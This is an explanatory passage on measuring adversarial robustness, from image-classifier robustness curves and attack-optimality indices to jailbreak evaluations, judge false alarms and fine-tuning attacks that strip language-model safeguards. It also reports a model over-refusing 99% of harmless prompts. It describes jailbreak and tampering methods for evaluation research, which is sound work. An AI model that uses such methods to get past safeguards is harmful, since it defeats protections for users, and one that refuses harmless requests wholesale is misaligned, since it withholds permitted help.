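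Publishing the score both with and without the disputed attack is useful when people can't agree on a rule. For A and B, the lowest accuracies would be 1% and 2% with the third attack and 52% and 45% without it, listed with each attack's epsilon and settings. Readers can then see that the ranking depends on one attack and judge whether it belongs. However, later papers may quote only the higher figures. If the third attack was valid at the same epsilon, those figures overstate the models' robustness and should be reported only as results for the weaker attacks.

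Separate scores for each threat model are the best default. Each score should be a per-input worst case over all valid attacks with the same norm, epsilon and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. If the third attack used 32/255, the report on A and B would have one line for 8/255, where A may be ahead, and another for 32/255, where both are near zero, and no attack would need to be excluded. Separate scores don't give an overall winner, so a reader who needs one has to decide which perturbations matter for the task. Averaging the scores would also involve that decision, but would leave it unstated.

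## Reporting accuracy at every perturbation size

When people disagree about which epsilon to use, an evaluator can report robust accuracy at every value. A robustness curve plots accuracy under attack against epsilon. It starts at clean accuracy, where epsilon is zero, and falls as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed the name for a version that plots error rate instead of accuracy. Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommended plotting accuracy until it reaches zero.

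Many researchers continued to use a single perturbation size, or epsilon. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported only one epsilon, and five examined a wide range.

### From smallest perturbations to a curve

An evaluator could draw the curve by running PGD at many epsilons. A minimum-norm attack is more direct because it searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail, without needing epsilon set beforehand. One common method keeps a temporary limit on perturbation size for each image. If the search succeeds within that limit, the attack lowers the limit towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and if the search fails, the attack raises it. These adjustments get smaller as the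 search continues.

The evaluator then needs one number per picture: d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Robust accuracy at any epsilon follows by counting:

robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with d > ε

The table gives invented values of d, in units of 1/255, for two models and five pictures. Model A gets the first picture wrong without any attack, so its d for that picture is zero.

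| Picture | Model A | Model B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 28 | 10 | 28 |

At an epsilon of 8/255, model A still classifies pictures 4 and 5 correctly, and model B still classifies pictures 3, 4 and 5 correctly. B therefore ranks first, with 60% accuracy against 40%. At 12/255, A ranks first, with 20% against 0%. Both measurements are correct. B leads or ties at every epsilon below 10/255, and A leads from there until 28/255, where it misclassifies its last picture.

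A curve made by counting can never rise as epsilon grows, so it avoids absurd results such as the ballot-reading network's measured accuracy rising with epsilon.

Attacks built for a fixed epsilon can also supply the distances. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran a binary search over epsilon for each image to find the smallest value at which such an attack succeeded.

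### Curves that cross in practice

Risse and colleagues plotted curves for five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The table shows the networks' accuracies under L∞ attacks, calculated from their error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss, from work on provable defences | 57% | 43% | 27% |
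| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy at 1/255 but the lowest of the four robust methods at 8/255. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings, so the true accuracies may be lower and the curves may cross at slightly different points. But the attack alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap at 8/255.

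Two classifiers' accuracy curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no values in common, a dataset and two classifiers exist where one classifier is more accurate at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. They construct the dataset by placing points at chosen distances from the two decision boundaries, so that the classifiers alternately lose accuracy as the perturbation size grows.

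*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests that models on either side of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may simply be most robust at different epsilons. Clean accuracy is the point on the curve where epsilon is zero.

A curve can also show that training concentrated on one epsilon. Risse and colleagues examined networks trained at 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance, and a single score at 0.1 would not show this.

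### AttackBench and the attack frontier

A weak attack may make the whole curve too high. The attack frontier reduces this problem by using the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a pool found for each picture. At each epsilon, it gives the same score as the per-input worst case over the pool.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used this frontier to grade the attacks themselves. Theirs is the comparison of 102 attack implementations described earlier, in which each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per picture. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient. They called their measure optimality, and later work calls it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

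AOI = ( c · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve ) / ( c · ε₀ − area under the frontier )

Here c is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas are computed over epsilons from zero to ε₀. The index is 0 for an attack that never succeeds in that range, since its curve stays flat with area c · ε₀, and 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every picture.

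The area under a complete curve is the average of the pictures' distances d. In the example, each of the five pictures adds a strip one fifth high and d long, so the area for model A is (0 + 2 + 6 + 9 + 28) / 5 = 9, in units of 1/255.

Suppose model A's distances in the table are the frontier and another attack finds distances of 0, 4, 6, 12 and 28. The second attack's area is 10. With a clean accuracy of 0.8 and an ε₀ of 28, c · ε₀ is 22.4, so the index is 12.4 / 13.4, or 93%.

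Cinà and colleagues grade each attack by averaging its index over all models. On CIFAR-10, the best single attack scored 98.4% under L0, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L∞. Even the best attacks missed smaller perturbations that others found, which is a reason to combine attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

### Ranking models without choosing an epsilon

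*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, uses this measure to build attack ensembles and then ranks defended models by their whole curves. It covers 20 models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each, under four norms. The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its limit for each picture. Many of the attacks run from five random starting points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

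Running everything would be too slow, so a program chooses how many queries to give each attack. It starts with none and repeatedly adds queries where they raise the average AOI most per extra query. The researchers used 17 of the models to build ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, then tested the ensembles on the other 13 models.

With 12,000 queries, the ensemble's AOI matched or beat AutoAttack's on all 13 test models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. The L∞ averages are close, at about 99.6% and 99.2%. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers ran it at ten epsilons per model and joined the points with straight lines, which could explain part of such a small gap.

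At the usual fixed epsilons, the ensemble beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points under L2. Under L∞ it did worse by 0.2 points, and matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models. The new method is therefore no improvement for someone who only wants the score at 8/255. AutoAttack also used at most 7,566 queries per image at its one epsilon, though the larger ensemble produces a whole curve of accuracy against epsilon.

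Changing epsilon reordered the models considerably. The researchers ranked them by AutoAttack score at ten epsilons. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

Ranks exaggerate some of these changes because many models have similar scores. At the usual L2 epsilon of 0.5, five CIFAR-10 models scored between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a difference of 17 images out of 1,000 could move one of them four places. The curves do cross, but readers need the accuracy gaps as well as the ranks to judge how much a crossing matters.

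To get a single ranking, *Adversarial Frontiers* defines a defence frontier. For each picture, it takes the distance d from whichever model was hardest to fool, as in the last column of the example. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then:

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

The frontier in the example has an area of 10.8. Model A's area is 9, so its DOI is 83%. Model B's area is 7.2, so its DOI is 67%.

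The DOI divides every model's area by the same number, so it ranks models exactly as their average distances do. Adding a strong new model can lower the other models' scores but can't change their order, though it could under a rule that excludes any attack every model fails.

Each norm still needs its own curve and ranking. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under L∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms. A model trained against L1 attacks was among the top three under L0, L1 and L2, but ranked 16th of 20 under L∞.

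### What the area counts

Model A has the higher DOI in the example, although B does at least as well on four of the five pictures and at every epsilon below 10/255. A's advantage comes entirely from picture 5, which counts for more because A fails on it only when the change reaches 28/255. Changes that large can fool people too, so part of A's advantage may come from sizes at which the original label is no longer right.

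Both indices have this problem. The AOI covers every epsilon up to the one at which the attack frontier reaches zero, which depends on the most resistant picture. The DOI uses the epsilon at which the defence frontier reaches zero, which depends on the most resistant picture for any model in the pool. All models share this upper limit, which makes their areas comparable but doesn't keep the perturbations small. The three limitations that *Adversarial Frontiers* lists for its method don't include changes in the true label.

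The upper limit also affects how good an attack looks. One very resistant picture can raise the limit and make a mediocre attack look nearly optimal. Suppose that, under both the frontier and the other attack, picture 5 fooled model A at 12/255 instead of 28/255. The other attack would still miss the best perturbations for pictures 2 and 4 by the same amounts, but its AOI would fall from 93% to 74%.

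An evaluator can cap the distances at a stated size. With a cap of 16/255 in the example, model A's average falls to 6.6 while B's stays at 7.2, and B ranks first. But the evaluator still has to choose the cap, which is open to the same dispute as the choice of epsilon. Risse and colleagues accept that curves don't remove the need for a sense of scale, especially where they cross. In their data, the closest pictures from different classes were 0.88 apart for MNIST digits and 0.07 apart for German traffic signs, so no single cap would suit both.

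A DOI of 100% may also be impossible. When an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, no single model can classify both correctly, but one model may get the cat right and another the dog. The defence frontier then counts both as surviving the attack. This lowers every model's DOI without changing how the models rank.

A similar average has already turned out to be misleading for certified defences. Randomized smoothing certifies a radius for each picture, within which no L2 perturbation changes the classifier's answer, and researchers often compare training methods by the average radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier which always gives the same answer can reach any average, however high, if it classifies enough noisy copies of each picture.

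They also found that leading training methods had raised the average by improving on easy pictures while getting worse on hard ones. To test this explanation, they discarded hard pictures during training, gave more weight to easy ones, and made some other changes. The resulting method set a new record for the average on CIFAR-10.

The comparison with the DOI is only partial, because in randomized smoothing the radius grows very steeply as the model becomes almost certain. Sun and colleagues therefore found a stronger bias towards easy pictures than a plain average of distances would produce. But a plain average also rises when an already safe picture is made safer. A classifier that always answered "cat" would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 at every epsilon. If those pictures counted as having the largest possible L∞ distance, 1, its average would be 0.1, or 25.5/255, nearly three times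 model A's. The published pool contains no such classifier, but a team that trained its models to raise the DOI could move partway towards one.

### Minimum-norm attacks can be undertuned too

Minimum-norm attacks protect against one kind of overtuning, as long as the evaluator measures d from the original picture. If such an attack moves a picture too far, d includes the extra distance, which makes the model look more robust.

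Attacks with default settings can be too weak, and the best settings differ from model to model. Risse and colleagues raised the number of search steps in their L1 and L2 attacks from 5 to 10 because the library's default gave worse results. *Adversarial Frontiers* ran its existing attacks with default settings, apart from one change under L0, so better settings might lower some of its accuracy curves.

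*AttackBench* shows how much ordinary settings can change an attack's score. To turn Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack, it searches for the smallest epsilon at which the attack succeeds. It doubles epsilon after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range containing that value, then narrows the range. All these runs share one query budget. One software library started Auto-PGD from five random points instead of one, which used up the budget before the search reached small epsilons, so its version scored much lower than another library's under L1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, two versions with different default losses scored 97% and 39.1% under L∞.

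A high AOI can't rule out such problems, because it compares an attack only with others in the same pool. If a model's misleading gradients weaken every attack in the pool, the frontier will be too high and a poor attack can still score close to 100%. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool uses only gradient-based attacks and doesn't fairly test models that mask their gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square, which needs no gradients.

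The same caution applies to the paper's recommendation to reject a new model if its curve under the 4,000-query ensemble is already below an established model's curve under the 12,000-query ensemble. More queries could only lower the new model's curve further. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack outside the pool might lower it below the new model's curve. So this shortcut saves computing time but doesn't prove which model is more robust.

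### When the limit is already fixed

Someone deploying a model may have a fixed limit on perturbation size, set by a contract or by what the system can detect. They need the accuracy at that epsilon, because an average over other sizes can lead them to choose a model that is less accurate there.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9% accuracy at an L2 epsilon of 0.5, while one trained only against L∞ attacks kept 70.3%. Their DOIs under L2 were nearly the same, at 60.4% and 59.5%, because the first model did better at larger perturbations. A deployer whose limit is 0.5 would gain more than 11 points of accuracy by choosing the second model.

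The paper itself says that the area under the curve doesn't show at which perturbation sizes a model is strong, and that practitioners should consider which sizes matter for their use. The clearest report gives the whole curve, marks the required epsilon and states the accuracy there. If the deployer later finds that attackers can make larger changes, the curve shows at what size the other model becomes better.

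## The same problem in tests of language models

A robustness curve needs a scale for the size of a change, but there is no agreed scale for text. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for attacking language models, gives two reasons why limits like epsilon are of little use for prompts. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can swap but can't shift slightly, and real attackers can usually type almost anything.

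Evaluators also score attacks on language models differently from attacks in image tests. In the most common kind of test, they take a list of harmful requests that the model should refuse and look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that make it comply. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack works. A misleadingly strong attack therefore tends to produce a success rate near 100%, where an image test would produce an accuracy near zero. Replies have no correct label, so a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each one counts as harmful.

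### What researchers limit instead of pixels

| Limit on | Usual measure | Risk if the limit is too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model | L∞ or L2 norm | The model's output turns into nonsense |
| Activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers | L∞ or L2 norm | The model's output turns into nonsense |
| Edited tokens | Share of tokens inserted or replaced | The question changes its meaning |
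| Fluency | Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text | A simple filter could catch the prompt |
| Effort | Queries, running time or arithmetic operations | Judging errors accumulate over many attempts |

Limits on changes to embeddings and activations are the closest equivalent to an image epsilon, and PGD works on both much as it does on pixels. These limits only make sense for an attacker who has the model's weights, because users can't enter an altered embedding through a text prompt.

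These limits have no customary value like 8/255. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used attacks during training to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, more robust. They allowed L2 changes of up to 6 in the embeddings and in four deeper layers. Raising the limit made jailbreaks less successful, with little further gain beyond 1. They tested the finished model with ordinary jailbreak prompts, so their limit of 6 isn't a standard for evaluations.

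### When the attack breaks the output

During training, a language model receives only the embeddings of real tokens. If an attack moves the embeddings far enough, the input is unlike anything the model was trained on, and its reply may become repetitive or meaningless.

Suppose an attack makes a language model answer a harmful request with random words. A judge that only checks for a refusal counts this as a success, which makes the model look less robust than it is. A judge that checks whether the reply would help someone do harm counts it as a failure. This can make the model look more robust than it is, because a gentler attack might have produced a useful reply. In image classification, the error only makes the model look less robust, since any wrong label counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

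In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that can fail if it is too strong. They had models give an answer and then explain it. The attack succeeded if the answer stayed right but the reasoning became wrong. At each of five steps, the attack changed the question's embeddings to alter the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible, then clipped every change to within epsilon.

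The researchers tried five epsilons from 0.005 to 0.05 on Llama-3-8B. Larger values left fewer questions unaffected but produced more wrong answers, so success usually peaked in the middle. They chose 0.02 for SingleEq, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, and 0.03 for StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions. For GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, they chose 0.005, the smallest value they tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

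Jiang and colleagues then used the same epsilons on four other models. The table shows the results on SingleEq at an epsilon of 0.02, as percentages of the questions each model answered correctly before the attack. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | Answer and reasoning right | Answer right, reasoning wrong (success) | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
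| Zephyr-7B-beta | 70.6% | 2.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.9% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9% | 0.5% | 97.6% |

The attack almost never succeeded on Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, for opposite reasons. It left most of Mistral-7B's answers and reasoning intact, but it made nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers wrong. Someone who saw only the success rates would think both models were robust. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by using the first column as their measure of robustness. The figures show that an epsilon chosen on one model can be far too weak for a second and far too strong for a third, though they don't show how many of the wrong answers were nonsense.

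Editing tokens had a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues inserted extra tokens into GSM8K questions for Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 12.7% with insertions equal to 10% of the question's length, 15.2% at 20%, 6.4% at 30% and 1.5% at 40%. At 40%, more than half the answers were wrong. The rates at 10% and 20% are too close to show exactly where the peak lies, but the rate clearly falls after that.

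Two of their checks resemble those for image attacks. Inserting random tokens had a success rate of 10.0% on GSM8K, compared with 14.7% for the full attack, so most of the effect needed no optimization. People who compared the original and edited questions found that the edits had preserved the meaning in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. A bigger worry is that GPT-3.5, which assessed the reasoning, agreed with people only about 80% of the time. An error rate that high could account for much of a success rate of 5% or 15%.

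### Judges that see harm where people don't

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how often people agree with automated judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, flag the replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. Even that figure may overstate the danger, because the labels measured whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

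Four other judges then assessed a selection of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless, and did little better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judges than the paper's title suggests, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the selection, which left out the obvious refusals that judges find easy. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

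False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N repeats a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in this study, and standard scoring counts the attack as a success if the judge flags any reply. The chance of an error therefore grows with each attempt, as it does with randomized image classifiers. Suppose the model never says anything harmful, but the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each reply, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

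In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed, it had the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Running an attack for longer didn't clearly make people rate the replies as more harmful either. One of the five attacks uses a judge's score to guide its search, so it can raise that score by finding replies that the judge scores as more harmful than they are.

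Judges also disagree with each other. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that their success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A new defence can therefore appear to work because it changes the model's style in a way that one judge misreads. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

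A success rate near zero can be misleading even if the judge is right about every reply, because a model that refuses everything is never harmful but is also useless. Merzouk and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts that sound toxic but are harmless to their model and to one trained by an earlier method, which had a similarly low success rate on harmful requests. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, their version refused 66%, and the model trained by the earlier method refused 99%.

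### Tests that retrain the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, to remove its safeguards. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, much as step size determines how far each PGD step moves a picture. But fine-tuning tests normally have no projection to bring the weights back, so nothing limits the damage that large steps can do to the model.

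If the learning rate is too high, fine-tuning may destroy the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. Some safeguards work by unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. To test them, evaluators fine-tune the model briefly and count how many questions it can answer again. A ruined model would answer few of them, and the evaluator might credit the safeguard. This follows from how the test works, but documented cases are hard to find, and experiments with different learning rates give a mixed picture:

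- Too low a rate clearly makes the test too weak. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), lowering the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ left fine-tuning with almost no effect on the models' accuracy on questions about hazardous biology.
- The best rate may lie in a narrow range. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmful data did most damage to unlearning at rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and fine-tuning on harmless data between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.
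- A high rate doesn't always make an attack look weaker. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, the measured harmfulness of replies rose to a plateau and stayed there.

The plateau doesn't show that the models kept their abilities, because a harmfulness score can stay high when a model is badly damaged. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed this in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open models against nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the model. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. They then chose the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1) among those that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

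Without the requirement to preserve ability, the highest-scoring settings sometimes severely damaged the model. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, yet StrongREJECT still rated its replies as harmful. The damage therefore produced a false success, though on a test that grades factual answers it would probably have produced a false failure.

With the requirement in place, every model's worst-case score across the nine attacks was above 0.74. These scores come from a judge whose flags people mostly rejected in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. False alarms are probably a smaller problem here, because fine-tuned models comply with many requests, whereas most jailbreak attempts fail.

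A model can also seem to resist tampering because it was already less capable before the attack. TAR, a defence from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its designers tested it with up to 26 set-ups and found that its resistance varied at some learning rates not used in training. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. About 8 points of that gap came from wrongly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers, so some of TAR's apparent protection may be lost ability.

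A defence can look excellent or useless depending on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues weakened one attack by allowing at most 64 training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. Against this weakened attack, a defence called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every model scored at least 0.82 with either of the two defences they tuned this way.

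Many studies still test at one strength. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) fine-tunes every model on 50 documents at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The paper defends this by claiming only that its ranking of the models is valid for that fixed effort. That limit is reasonable, but the ranking might not hold under a stronger attack. Image models change rank as epsilon grows, and models that have unlearned something could do the same as fine-tuning gets stronger.

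### Bugs in both directions

Beyer and colleagues measured how small implementation choices affect the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the filter for unusable tokens and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

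In another test, on Llama-2-7B, mishandling a single invisible space character reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. *AdversariaLLM* reports an improvement of up to 28% from correcting such errors, probably from the same experiment. These bugs weaken the attack, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Other bugs have the opposite effect. GCG searches over token sequences, but a user can only send text, which the model's software splits into tokens. Some sequences can't arise from any text, for example because the software would merge the end of the request with the start of the added string. A success with such a sequence is outside the threat model, like an image perturbation larger than epsilon. Earlier programs missed merges at the edges of the added string because they checked it on its own, so *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG, this check caught 2%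 more impossible sequences than existing filters and affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the old filters were impossible.

Repeating an attack with the saved prompt is a sensible check, but the reply can change because of how the software processes prompts. When common software processed prompts of different lengths together, Llama 3.1 8B's replies matched its replies to the same prompts run alone only 19% of the time. *AdversariaLLM*'s corrected version raised this to 71%.

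Small test sets add uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many differences between published attacks are smaller than the width of that interval.

### Attempts at a standard budget

When there is no limit on the size of a change, researchers often compare attacks by effort. A limit on effort differs from epsilon because it makes the length of the search part of what the test measures.

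Two attacks can rank differently depending on whether their budget is measured in computation or in replies from the target. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes through a model for each request when GCG runs with default settings, but only one full reply from the target. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, needs about 60,000 passes but up to 60 replies. PAIR therefore uses less computation, but GCG has the advantage if the target's owner limits the number of replies. Beyer and colleagues say that a fair comparison should hold either the budget or the success rate fixed. *AdversariaLLM* records the queries, time and arithmetic operations used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample replies to it.

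Researchers in 2026 have not settled on one measure. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a benchmark from February 2026, keeps the settings from each attack's original paper and reports the average number of tokens used alongside the success rate. Keeping the original settings reproduces the attacks faithfully but leaves their budgets unequal.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), from June, converts all the work into arithmetic operations. For one forward pass, it uses the approximation:

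operations ≈ 2 × number of model parameters × number of tokens

Processing 500 tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 8 trillion operations. Researchers can compare very different attacks by adding up the attacker's, target's and judge's operations, and this total doesn't depend on the hardware.

*Fair ASR* (August 2026) objects that such a total mixes resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't calculate it for closed models. It instead gives every attack the same number of calls to the target. This limit suits an attacker who risks being blocked after too many requests, but it doesn't count any computation the attacker does between calls.

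Researchers can plot the success rate against whichever measure of effort they choose, much like a robustness curve. *AdversariaLLM* makes this easy by testing the prompt after every step of the search. But the judge's false alarms also accumulate along the curve, so the curve can keep rising after the attack has stopped finding anything harmful.
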